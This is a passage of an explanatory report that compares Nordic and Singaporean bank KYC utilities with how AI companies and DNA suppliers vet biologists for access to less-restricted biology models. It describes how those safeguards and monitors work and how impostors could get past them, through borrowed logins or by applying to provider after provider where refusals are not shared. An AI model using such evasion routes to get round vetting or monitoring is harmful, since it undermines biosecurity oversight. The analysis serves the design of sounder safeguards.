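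The company, which took the name Invidem in 2020, compared itself to a clearing house. To check Norrvik, the fictional pump maker, it would first have collected what it could from public sources such as the company register, then asked Norrvik for the rest, including papers on the aunt's Luxembourg holding company. Its staff would have verified the answers and put them in a standard file. Invidem would have sold the file to the payroll bank, the export bank and the lender, and Norrvik's main benefit would have been saving time. Invidem bought its technology under long-term contracts, according to BIIA's *Invidem partners with Encompass and iMeta Technologies*. Encompass supplied automated data gathering, and iMeta supplied the system for managing the files.

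Invidem sold only facts. Privacy and competition law limited what it could handle, so it didn't assess risk or pass one bank's opinion on to another. Bornstein also worried that a company wrongly marked as "a bad guy" might never get a bank account again.

The banks had planned to open in 2020, then in the first half of 2021. The service started in September 2021, and RegTech Analyst's *Invidem launches KYC services in the Nordics* quoted Bornstein as saying that the road to launch "has not been easy". She told The Paypers that the company had about 40 employees and that people often noticed very late how parts of the problem depended on one another. Invidem had hoped to sell to other Nordic banks, and later to insurers and law firms, but it had only just signed its first client from outside the owner banks by April 2022, according to *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner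 client in the Nordics* (Constantinovici, 2022).

### What the owners spent

Swedbank's accounts are the best evidence of the cost. Its *Annual and Sustainability Report 2022* records payments into Invidem of SEK 25 million in 2021 and SEK 49 million in 2022, and values the bank's stake at SEK 122 million, so the bank must have put in about SEK 48 million before 2021. The *Annual and Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) records a last payment of SEK 3 million and writes the whole stake down to zero.

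The six banks had agreed to invest equal amounts, and Swedbank owned one-sixth of the company. If the others paid what Swedbank paid, the total was about SEK 750 million, or nearly 70 million euros:

| Period | Swedbank's payments (SEK millions) | Estimate for all six banks (SEK millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 48 | 288 |
| 2021 | 25 | 150 |
| 2022 | 49 | 294 |
| 2023 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 125 | 750 |

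The estimate leaves out whatever the banks spent connecting their own systems and any fees they paid for data. The owners put in about twice as much in 2022, Invidem's first full year of service, as in 2021, when it was still finishing its platform for most of the year, so its income evidently did not cover its costs even after it opened. The owners' payments then almost stopped, which suggests they had lost faith in the company by early 2023.

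Swedbank didn't explain the write-down or give a closing date, and none of the six owners appears to have published a reason. Vixio reports a common view that shared KYC utilities usually fail because of cost. McKinsey, in comments that BIIA reprinted, blamed their failures on weak commitment from banks, overly ambitious designs, and privacy concerns. These comments predate the write-down, so they can't settle what happened at Invidem.

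A lack of early bank backing doesn't explain Invidem's end. McKinsey's consultants thought a utility would fare better if banks founded it and invested in it from the start, and Invidem met that condition. But its owners may have been retreating from joint projects more generally, in which case Invidem's own performance may not have been the only reason it ended. In 2023 Swedbank also wrote down its one-sixth share of P27, a Nordic payments platform, by SEK 114 million.

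### The price of one standard

Invidem's founders thought its great advantage was its common standard of more than 200 data points. Bornstein believed that other banks would follow because six had already agreed on it. That agreement was hard to reach because each of the four countries had its own approach to the rules and each bank asked its questions in its own way.

A common standard grows because it has to include every bank's questions. Suppose the six banks all ask a company the same 100 questions and each adds 20 of its own. A standard that satisfies all six has 220 questions, although no single bank asks more than 120. Norrvik uses three of the banks and would otherwise answer 360 questions, many of them the same. Under the common standard it answers 220, including 60 that none of its banks wanted to ask.

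The banks could instead agree on only the 100 shared questions. Norrvik would then answer 160, the shared 100 once and 20 more for each of its three banks. That is less work, but Norrvik would deal with four organisations instead of three, and it might reasonably feel cheated if it had been promised a single form.

The members also have to keep agreeing on the standard. If Norway's regulator issues new guidance or one bank tightens its policy, they must renegotiate the standard or let the affected banks ask extra questions, which gradually erodes the utility's main attraction. Each bank also has to connect the standard to its own software. With 200 data points and six banks, that means about 1,200 connections to build, test and maintain.

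### Singapore's three bills

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, began work on a shared know-your-customer utility in February 2017, according to Vixio. That July, an official announced that several banks were building a joint utility (O'Neill, 2017, *Singapore Banks, Regulator Join Forces On New KYC Venture*).

Ravi Menon, the authority's managing director, said that November that the utility would collect customers' documents, identify and verify them, and screen customers against sanctions lists and blacklists. He hoped it would open in 2018, according to BloombergQuint's *Singapore Steps Up Fintech Initiatives as Festival Unfolds*. It would have done more than Invidem, whose published description doesn't include screening.

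A year later, Menon (2018) announced in *Singapore FinTech*, a speech at the city's annual technology festival, that the authority had paused the project. He said the banks had made good progress in harmonising their checks and connecting their systems to the planned utility, but that it was going to cost them more than it saved. "We tried, we failed," he added. His account is the clearest first-hand explanation for stopping such a project.

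According to Vixio, the project cost more than expected in all three main areas. The first was the platform and integrating its parts. A utility pays for this once, so each new member reduces the others' share.

The second was moving the banks' old customer records into the utility. Each bank had built its files to its own requirements, so somebody would have to compare them with the new standard and fill the gaps. If a bank had 20,000 company customers and spent three hours on each file (both figures are invented), the work would take 60,000 hours, or a year for about 38 people, before the bank avoided a single check. India spared its banks this upfront work by letting them add old records gradually over many years.

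The third cost was changing each bank's own technology and working routines. Sharing doesn't reduce this cost, because every new member has to pay it. A large bank with an expensive system of its own might pay the most to connect and save the least.

The Association of Banks in Singapore drew a similar lesson in its public summary, *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*. It called bringing different banks together and building one complete service for every type of client "challenging and expensive", and suggested starting smaller, dividing up the market or finding better technology. The association also said in its full report that participants' "widely divergent" needs had made the project longer and more complicated, according to Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders’ “widely divergent” needs were a challenge for halted KYC project*.

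The forecasts had been much more optimistic. KPMG's *Could blockchain be the foundation of a viable KYC utility?* (2018) estimated savings of 25 to 50 per cent from a separate Singapore prototype, which the firm tested between February and May 2017. The consultancy Capgemini calculated that sharing could halve the cost of collecting KYC data, though Vixio calls estimates of this kind tenuous. Such forecasts can be right about the duplicated work and still mislead if they leave out the cost of handling old records and of changing every bank's software.

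Singapore had more success with individuals. Menon told the festival that it had "substantially solved" the problem for them through MyInfo, a service that lets people give a bank access to data the government has already verified. More than 20 financial institutions were using it. One bank doesn't need to trust another bank's check, because both can get the data from the government. But no single government source holds everything a bank needs to know about a company with foreign owners.

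The authority kept pursuing shared checks on companies. Menon later said it was "taking another crack at it" with the Bank for International Settlements, according to East & Partners' *BIS and MAS to work on centralised know-your-customer project*. The authority also set up Cosmic, a platform on which banks exchange information about suspicious customers. Jeffery Lee of DBS Bank compared it to warning the neighbours about a burglary. Sharing was voluntary at first, but the authority planned to make some of it compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*.

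Cosmic lets banks warn each other about customers, which the utility would probably have done badly. The Association of Banks had complained that criminals exploit gaps between what different banks know, and a file of names and ownership papers would rarely have filled those gaps. A warning system also doesn't require banks to agree on a complete customer file or move every old record.

### When a utility breaks even

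A simple calculation helps explain why savings can be hard to achieve. Suppose each company needs a check in a given year and uses k of the member banks. Without a utility, the banks make k checks per company. With one, the utility checks each company once, and the banks repeat the check for a share r of the records they receive, for reasons such as their own liability. The utility therefore avoids k × (1 − r) − 1 checks per company.

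Let s be the cost of one check and F the utility's yearly cost apart from the checks themselves. The yearly gain is

n × s × (k × (1 − r) − 1) − F

The numbers below are assumptions, roughly Nordic in scale. Spreading Invidem's estimated SEK 750 million over five years gives 150 million a year, and another 50 million for upkeep brings F to 200 million. Let s be SEK 5,000, close to the 500 euros assumed earlier for working out Norrvik's ownership. Suppose 30,000 companies need a check each year and each uses three member banks, as Norrvik does.

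If banks never re-verify, the utility saves them 60,000 checks worth SEK 300 million, for a net gain of 100 million a year. Every ten percentage points of re-verification reduces that gain by 45 million. The gain disappears when they re-verify about 22 per cent of records, and if they re-verify half, they lose 125 million.

The number of banks per company matters just as much. If each company used two member banks instead of three, the banks would lose 50 million a year even if they trusted every record. Only members count, so if Norrvik's lender were a German bank outside the scheme, Norrvik would have two banks in this calculation. The next table gives the number of companies that the utility would have to check each year to cover its costs:

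| Member banks per company | No re-verification | 25% re-verified | 50% re-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80,000 | 320,000 | Never breaks even |
| 2 | 40,000 | 80,000 | Never breaks even |
| 3 | 20,000 | 32,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 13,333 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

When each company uses two banks and each bank re-verifies half the records, the utility saves the banks one check per company but has to do one itself. That leaves no savings to cover the cost of the platform, however many customers it has.

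Prices can make matters worse. In the example with three banks, the utility spends SEK 150 million on checks and SEK 200 million on everything else, and sells 90,000 records. To cover its costs, it must charge about SEK 3,900 per record, compared with SEK 5,000 for a bank's own check. If the banks check some customers themselves and buy 20,000 fewer records, the utility must charge SEK 5,000. The remaining buyers then save nothing, and as they leave, the price rises further.

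The figure of 30,000 companies a year may be too high. The four Nordic countries have about 28 million people and probably no more than a few tens of thousands of large and medium-sized companies, the group Invidem was to serve first. If there were 25,000 of them and each needed a check every two and a half years on average, the utility would check 10,000 companies a year. With three banks per company, it would lose 100 million a year even without any re-verification.

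Invidem's plan to add private customers later would have raised n enormously but lowered s, because ordinary account holders are cheap to check. Checking a large group with owners in several countries may cost a bank far more than SEK 5,000. At SEK 20,000 a check, with three banks per company and no re-verification, 5,000 companies a year would be enough. The result depends heavily on which customers the utility serves, and both s and k are highest for big companies with complicated ownership.

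### Whether the banks stopped too early

Before Invidem closed, Bornstein argued that a project that hasn't yet proved itself is different from an established failure. Her argument is partly supported by how a utility's finances work, because it pays for its platform at the start and earns its savings slowly. Suppose the example utility adds 6,000 companies a year until it reaches 30,000, and its costs stay at SEK 200 million a year. Without re-verification, it is SEK 220 million behind after two years but breaks even by the end of the sixth, so an owner who judged it after two years would close a project that was on course to pay for itself.

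India's registry would also have looked like a failure in its first three years, when institutions downloaded few of its records. But the Indian government could wait and could make institutions upload records, while Invidem's owners had to keep paying for a service that other banks did not have to use.

But the owners' decision is also evidence against this view, because they knew how many files Invidem had sold and how many their own staff had checked again. By 2023 they had already paid for the platform, so they only needed future savings to exceed future costs. If upkeep had been SEK 50 million a year, about 5,000 companies with three banks each would have covered it. Since the owners still abandoned Invidem, either they didn't expect to reach even that many companies, or it cost much more to run than the example assumes. The estimated SEK 294 million they paid in during 2022 makes the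 second explanation plausible.

The argument from scale is weaker for Singapore. Its utility never opened, so nobody can know how many banks would have joined, but Menon's objection went beyond slow early growth. He expected the proposed solution to cost more than it saved. That was also a forecast, and the planners may have underestimated later savings, but they had tested it against the banks' own systems and were eager to see the utility succeed.

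The Singapore bankers' advice to start smaller is sound only if the small utility picks the right customers. If it served only large groups that each use 12 member banks, and cost SEK 20 million a year instead of 200 million, it would break even with about 360 groups a year at SEK 5,000 a check. If the banks re-verified half the records, it would need 800.

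## How AI and biological tool providers check researchers now

Lena Ortiz is a fictional microbiologist who runs a small lab at an American university and wants to make a vaccine against a virus that kills farmed salmon. She would like to plan the experiments with AI models from two companies, design a protein with software, and order the DNA from a supplier. A careful provider would want to check her identity (whether she is really Lena Ortiz), her affiliation (whether she belongs to a legitimate institution), and her purpose (whether what she plans to do with the tool is acceptable).

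A bank checks similar things about a customer, but the law specifies which evidence it must collect. Lena's providers mostly write their own rules, and each one vets her from the beginning.

### What AI companies offer to vetted biologists

Much of the knowledge Lena needs is dual-use, meaning that it could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. AI companies train their general models to be cautious with it, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that this causes "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic now let scientists past some of these restrictions after a check. OpenAI has several such routes:

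| Route | Who may apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, special access programme | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers in dual-use areas |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations whose research purpose fits their mission | General models, for approved biology work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business contract | A biology model for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments |
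| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind Research | The same, after a further review | More capable biology models with looser monitoring |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI released it to business customers in the United States in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported at the launch that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that AI developers use for training.

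OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the June version, says the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats control over who can use it as the main safeguard. The model should still refuse requests that would clearly help someone make a weapon. But OpenAI doesn't run the automated monitors that could block a dangerous answer as the model writes it, so if it approves the wrong customer, it may find out only after the model has given such an answer.

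Anthropic instead separates its customers by model version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block or limit risky work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 75.3 per cent, so the safeguards barely hinder the average scientist. They could hinder Lena much more, because her questions are about a virus. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries, and that biologists would have to use its Opus models for the time being. It was then setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

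### How an application works

Lena's university has no contract with OpenAI, so she applies through a plan for academic labs at American universities, under which the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the lab, applies. If the university had an enterprise contract, she would have to go through its administrator, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains. A lab in Norway couldn't use the academic plan and would need a business contract.

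To apply for a company or a whole institution, an employee authorised to represent it signs in, selects the organisation, completes a verification step, and describes the research and the intended use. OpenAI's staff review the application. If they approve it, a verified owner or administrator at the institution accepts the terms and authorises activation. *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the research preview, also required the applicant to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information.

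The reviewers look mainly at the organisation. According to the system card, they consider whether it has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper research governance, and control over who logs in. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. On the preview form, good governance meant having a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. A pharmaceutical company already has all of these, but Lena has only a safety officer and perhaps a shared spreadsheet of who has which password.

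OpenAI doesn't publish how it weighs each item or what an applicant needs to pass. The system card reports the model's results on ten evaluations, but not how many organisations applied, how many OpenAI rejected, or how many approvals it later regretted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the check is strict.

Governments sometimes apply for access and sometimes decide who gets it. OpenAI has a separate route for government bodies working on biodefence and public health, and its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model for projects such as disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Anthropic once restored an earlier Mythos model to a set of American organisations only after the US government approved.

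### What happens after approval

A bank must update a customer's file on a schedule. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets no schedule, but it requires customers, for as long as they use the programme, to report any material change in the information they gave the company. Customers may use the models only for the work in their approved application, and must report actual or suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, and it can suspend or end access without a refund.

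The terms also require the customer to cover OpenAI's costs if somebody uses the customer's login in breach of the terms and a third party sues, unless the customer is a government body that the law bars from making such a promise. A university's lawyers may take longer to review that clause than OpenAI takes to vet Lena.

OpenAI monitors approved customers' activity with automated classifiers, account information and, in some cases, specialist reviewers. It looks for signs of weapons work or hacking, and for use that no longer fits the approved purpose. If Lena's lab suddenly began asking about human respiratory viruses, the change itself could prompt a review. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

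Even a single company's approvals apply narrowly. A Discovery approval doesn't give access to the Research models. Approval for a ChatGPT workspace doesn't cover the separate account that programmers use to access the same model, and sharing a university email domain doesn't extend one lab's approval to another. In its comparable programme for cybersecurity, Anthropic tells applicants that approval doesn't carry over to their other organisations, and it counts a customer's Claude account and developer account as two organisations. Each approval is a grant that the customer can assign only to particular workspaces.

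Approvals are this narrow because each one partly depends on a particular lab's security, and the lab next door may leave its computers unlocked. But Indian banks, whose rules let one branch use another's customer check, reuse the part that doesn't depend on the branch. An AI company could do the same with a researcher's passport check.

### Free accounts are a different matter

Both companies also give scientists free or cheap access through programmes that are easily mistaken for safety vetting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires a faculty or postdoctoral post and a relevant publication in the past three years. Approved applicants get three free seats for up to 12 months. A separate OpenAI programme awards research credits tied to the account and institution in the application, so a scientist who changes university must apply again. For its discounted plan for scientists,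 Anthropic verifies the principal investigator, who then adds the rest of the lab.

None of this shows that a project is safe. Anthropic says that scientists who receive its credits get no exemption from its usage policy, although applicants to its rare disease programme whose work triggers the biology filters may be eligible for one. Still, these offers show what evidence of affiliation a provider can collect with little effort. A publication record is harder to fake than a letterhead, but requiring one disadvantages new doctoral students who have published nothing.

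### DNA synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order have been checking customers for longer than AI companies have. Many of the largest belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which formed in 2009 and issued the third version of its Harmonized Screening Protocol in 2024. Members compare each order with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also screen the customer against government lists of people and organisations they may not trade with. If the order matches a regulated pathogen, they ask more about who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

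How closely a company checks Lena therefore depends on what she orders. For a harmless fluorescent protein gene, she might need to provide little more than a name, an address and a payment. If she ordered a gene from a listed virus, the company would ask about her lab and her project. This resembles the extra due diligence that banks apply to high-risk customers, except that the order triggers the questions, so the same scientist can face them on one order and not on another.

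The American government tried to spread these practices through the researchers it funds. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 and amended it that September. Under the framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from companies that attested to following it. Those companies were to screen orders, verify that customers for worrying sequences were legitimate, report suspicious orders and keep records. In May 2025 an executive order directed the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and called for verifiable screening. The 2024 text therefore shows what the government wanted companies to check at the time, but it is not a good guide to their current obligations.

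Britain's science department published guidance in October 2024 for buyers and sellers of synthetic DNA. It likewise asks companies to check the customer as well as the sequence. The guidance is voluntary, so a company can skip the questions about customers if it finds they hurt business.

In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped them. That is a bad result, but it doesn't measure customer checks on their own. Each order had to pass a check on the sequence and a check on the buyer, and if the first raised no alarm, a company may never have started the second. The test is also at least two years old. A better test of customer vetting would send companies the same obviously worrying order from customers with sound and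 unsound credentials, and count how often each group received the DNA.

### Design software

Lena will probably face the fewest questions when she looks for software to design her protein. Many biological design tools are free to download, so no one has a chance to ask who she is. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models and reported in early 2025 that only about 3 per cent had any safeguards.

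Google DeepMind partly restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. In November 2024 it published the code but gave the trained parameters, without which the code is of little use, only to researchers who requested them for non-commercial work. The company can learn from these requests who has the model, but it can't see what they do with it, because the model runs on their own computers. It also can't easily take back a copy after handing it over.

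Some developers restrict the tool rather than vet its users. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its genome model Evo 2. The scientists whom Axios mentioned want similar controls on data. Vetting can't replace these controls for software that anyone may copy, and a shared register of researchers wouldn't help a developer that doesn't ask users to identify themselves.

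### Which answers could go into a shared record

Identity would be the easiest part to share. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* describes a check that Anthropic may ask users to complete with a government photo ID and a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and stores the data. The check doesn't depend on Lena's research or on which model she wants, so another provider could use the result if it trusted Persona and knew when the check was done. The check doesn't accept student cards or employee badges, which is sensible for proving identity but means it doesn't show where she works.

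Even a perfect identity check only confirms who someone is when they apply. Lena may pass it and then leave her account open for a visiting student. OpenAI handles this by making the institution responsible for who gets a login, for giving each user no more access than the work needs, and for removing people who no longer need it. In practice, OpenAI checks the institution and the person who signs, and relies on the institution for everyone else. OpenAI may therefore never have checked the identity of most people using GPT-Rosalind, and a shared record limited to applicants would not include them.

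Affiliation is also a fact, but it goes out of date quickly. Suppose postdocs stay three years on average (an invented but plausible figure) and leave at a steady rate. After 12 months without updates, a record of postdocs would list the wrong workplace for about a third of them, though nearly all the names would still be right. A provider could ask the university again on the day it needs to know, if the university has an office that answers. Facts about the institution, such as its legal name, its biosafety committee and the person in charge of security, change more slowly.

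Purpose is the hardest check to reuse, because the answer depends on the tool. A company selling Lena a viral gene for her salmon vaccine wants to know whether her lab can handle it safely, while an AI company wants to know whether her questions fit the project she described. Either could reasonably approve her while the other refused. Providers could still share the documents behind these judgements, such as a project description or a dated approval from a biosafety committee.

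| | Evidence that providers use now | What a shared record could hold | What makes it go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID, live selfie | Name, type of document, method and date of the check | A borrowed or stolen login |
| Affiliation | Verification of the organisation, institutional email, a principal investigator's word | Institution, post, who confirmed it and when | The researcher moves |
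| Purpose | Description of the research, intended use | Project description, the institution's own approval | The project changes, or the next tool carries other risks |

An AI company's refusal would be awkward to record. OpenAI may turn Lena down because her lab has no insider-risk plan, but that would be no reason for a DNA company to refuse her an ordinary gene. If her record showed only "refused", she would look dangerous even though the problem was a shortage of staff.

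### Proposals for sharing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's access documents don't provide for accepting another company's approval, and they don't mention banks. The companies do have places to discuss such an arrangement. OpenAI's account of its biodefence work lists among its biosecurity partners the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

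The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called on the White House science office to bring government and industry together to design a way for DNA synthesis companies to share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious. Such a system would share warnings, so it would be closer to Singapore's Cosmic platform than to a registry of checked customers. It might stop a buyer whom one company had refused from trying the next, but Lena would still have to fill in the same forms. The plan also called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that verify their customers. Its passage on DNA synthesis doesn't cite the banks' experience, although people who work on biosecurity now commonly use the phrase "know your customer".

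SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that offers free screening software to synthesis companies, has worked on something closer to a reusable pass. Its design includes an electronic certificate that a researcher with permission to work on a particular pathogen can submit with an order, so that the software doesn't block it. The certificate covers only the permission for named sequences, not the other information in the customer's file, but it means the synthesis company doesn't have to assess the project itself for each order.

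A third arrangement already operates on a small scale. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues judged some of the data from their 2025 *Science* paper on DNA screening and AI protein design too sensitive to publish. They gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation that reviews requests on their behalf, checking who applicants are, where they work and what they want the data for. It does this for only one set of files so far, which lets its reviewers judge every purpose against the same risk. If it also vetted customers for an AI company and a DNA supplier, it could reuse a researcher's passport and university letter, but it would have to judge the purpose, such as work on the salmon virus, separately for each.

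## What the banking record suggests for shared researcher vetting

Lena Ortiz, the microbiologist working on a salmon vaccine, wants models from two AI companies and DNA from a supplier, and all three will vet her. Banks have spent more than a decade learning when one institution will accept another's customer checks. Their experience can only suggest what tool providers would do, since no group of AI companies appears to have shared researcher checks yet. Each lesson therefore pairs something banks did with a less certain inference about tool providers.

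### Who would bear the loss

Banks kept rechecking customers when they would have to answer for another institution's mistake. The Paypers describes banks' unwillingness to accept that risk as a barrier to shared utilities, and Treasury Today reports that uptake is still slow, partly because of worries about liability and trust. In December 2025 India made the institution that last updated a record responsible for the identity check, but there are no figures on whether banks now recheck less. The banking record is therefore better evidence that liability discourages banks from relying on shared checks than that reassigning liability solves the problem.

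Tool providers would start from a worse position than banks. If OpenAI accepted a passport check from Anthropic and the applicant turned out to be an impostor, no common supervisor could decide which company had failed, and no reliance rule would excuse either of them. The companies could assign responsibility by contract, but that would divide only their own losses, and most of the harm from a misused biology model would fall on people outside the contract.

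Banks repeated checks because supervisors could punish them for a bad one. Without that pressure, tool providers may check too little. Suppose, using invented figures, that one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor and one admitted impostor in 1,000 causes a disaster costing $10 billion. Skipping a perfect check then costs the public an average of $10,000 per applicant. If the disaster would cost the provider only $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, its own expected loss is $100 per applicant, so it has no financial reason to pay for a $200 check.

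In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose making research institutions responsible for vetting, in a scheme modeled on banks' KYC. Lena would apply through her university, which would confirm her identity and position and vouch for her project. The company hosting the model would keep a list of institutions it trusts, and a university that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its staff. Feldman and colleagues think companies could start at once, without new laws. But a university that vouched for the wrong person would lose only access and reputation, so the public would still bear most of the damage.

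Universities may also be unready to vouch for researchers. *After the Award* (2026) follows one case at an unnamed American university, where a provider had already granted a scientific team a workspace. University policy told staff to contact the technology office before acquiring even free AI products, so the lead scientist asked whether the planned use was allowed and whether an approval process existed. The study covers 18 days and records an automated receipt but no decision. One case proves little, and the author was the scientist who had applied. Still, a university that has no quick way to approve its own use of a tool would probably struggle to certify researchers to others.

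### What a shared record should contain

India's registry checks the format of a record but gives a lender little idea of how carefully the first bank verified the customer. It does flag records that began with only a phone code, and banks can act on that warning because it shows how the customer was verified.

Banking's experience suggests that Lena's record should show how, when and by whom each fact was checked. It might show that an identity company matched her face to her passport on 3 March, and that her university's biosafety officer confirmed her post on 10 March. The DNA supplier could then accept the identity check for two years but ask the university to reconfirm her post on the day of the order. If the record showed only "verified", the supplier would have to accept all of it or none. Naming the checker beside each fact would also avoid the doubt that arose in India over whether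 an institution that updates an address becomes responsible for an identity check it never made.

A good record still doesn't show who is using Lena's login. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists credential sharing and spoofing among the obstacles to giving verified scientists wider access. It adds that institutions differ in how well they oversee their staff.

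Providers could also measure how good their checks are, which the Indian registry's operator doesn't appear to have done. A tester would send in people with false credentials and count how many got through. If a check refused all 60 test impostors, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that it passes fewer than about 5 per cent of impostors of that kind. DNA screening offers a model for such tests. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, recommended that American grant recipients buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of how well they screen sequences. An assessor could test the customer check during the same visit.

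### Who holds the record

Swift's registry has lasted with banks writing and controlling their own records, but banks have supervisors who can contradict a false entry. Lena has no such supervisor, so if she wrote her own record, she could leave out the DNA company that stopped serving her last year.

A scheme could split the two kinds of control that Swift gives to one party, with the university or identity company writing and signing the facts and Lena deciding which providers see them. *KYR-Bio*, a paper from a 2026 hackathon, sketches such a credential. A reviewer would approve the researcher once, and AI companies, DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines could each verify the credential and then apply their own policy. The design has no record of use by real providers. It also doesn't need a central database, and *KYC Utilities and Beyond*, by CGAP, a group that works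 on access to finance for poor people, points out that not all of banks' collaborations on customer checks rely on one.

Lena shouldn't control cancellation. When she leaves the university, it must be able to cancel the entry for her post, and a provider must check with the university's system that the entry is still valid each time she presents it. Otherwise she could keep using last year's credential, much as a former employee might keep using an old staff card.

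### What it would cost

High costs ended Singapore's project, and researcher vetting is a smaller market than banking. If 10,000 labs each needed a check from three providers every year, at $200 a check, using one shared check per lab would save at most $4 million a year. If each provider rechecked half the records, the saving would fall to $1 million. By comparison, the estimated cost of the Nordic banks' Invidem, spread over five years, is about 14 million euros a year.

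These numbers are invented and leave out researchers' time. If each application takes a lab five hours, sparing 10,000 labs two applications each a year would save 100,000 hours. Researchers would gain that time but providers would pay for the platform, so providers might not build it even if it were worthwhile overall.

AI companies have an advantage that Singapore's banks lacked, because they began vetting biologists so recently that they have few old files to move. Their vetting software is also new and should be cheaper to change now than in five years. DNA companies have screened customers for much longer and would face more of the banks' difficulties.

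### Why purpose stays with each provider

In both Swift's registry and Invidem, banks shared facts about customers but kept the risk ratings to themselves. Invidem still closed, so this arrangement doesn't guarantee success.

The case for leaving purpose out of a shared record looks stronger for researchers than for bank customers, because the same scientist may be safe with one tool and not with another. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that best fits their work. If one company needs three levels for one profession, a single mark of approval is unlikely to suit both an AI company and a DNA supplier.

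Credentials don't establish a researcher's purpose either. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder counts five cases in *Anthropic report* (2026). A working scientist would presumably have passed identity and affiliation checks in all of them.

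Leaving the judgement to each provider can let too many dangerous projects through. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone on their own judgement, somebody acts more often than is best for everyone. If four of five AI companies refuse a dangerous project and the fifth accepts it, the project goes ahead. The paper proposes that people in this position should lean towards conforming with the others. A provider could follow that advice and still make its own decision by looking again at any project that another provider had refused on safety grounds.

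### Do repeated checks protect anyone?

A repeated check can catch an impostor whom the first one missed, so Lena's three checks may not be the kind of waste that banks tried to remove. How much the repetition helps depends on whether the impostor has to pass every check or only one.

If each check independently passes 5 per cent of impostors, the chance that an impostor fools both an AI company and a DNA supplier is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But if he needs only a model, and any one of five AI companies will do, the chance that all five refuse him is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 per cent, so at least one company would accept 22.6 per cent of impostors.

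If the five companies share one check and honour its refusals, only 5 per cent of impostors get in, but each of them can use all five models. Out of 1,000 impostors, five separate checks admit 226 people, while the shared check admits 50. Either way, impostors end up with 250 accounts in total. The shared check is much safer if one model is enough to do harm, but if harm takes several tools, sharing one check among all of them removes the protection of having to pass more than once.

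An impostor who wants to make something dangerous may need both a model and DNA. Suppose he can try five AI companies and five DNA suppliers, and needs one of each:

| Arrangement | Impostors who get both a model and DNA |
|---|---|
| Ten separate checks | 5.1% |
| One check shared by all ten, with shared refusals | 5% |
| One check shared by the AI companies and a different one shared by the DNA suppliers, with shared refusals | 0.25% |
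| Ten separate checks, with approvals shared by all ten but refusals kept private | 40.1% |

Ten separate checks do no better than one shared check, because a researcher rejected by one provider can try the others, which cancels the benefit of a second stage of vetting. Sharing works best among interchangeable providers, with a fresh check when the researcher moves from using an AI model to ordering DNA.

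The last arrangement is the most dangerous and the easiest to build by accident. An impostor can apply to one provider after another until one approves him, then use that approval everywhere. India's registry has this weakness because banks upload records of the customers they accept but not of those they reject. Wolcott (2024), in *Firms marketing super-fast customer on-boarding are vulnerable to account-opening, mule attacks*, reports warnings from industry experts that criminals target financial firms with very quick sign-up, some of which use shared KYC platforms. The warnings also cover other quick sign-up methods, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from sharing.

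### What independence assumes

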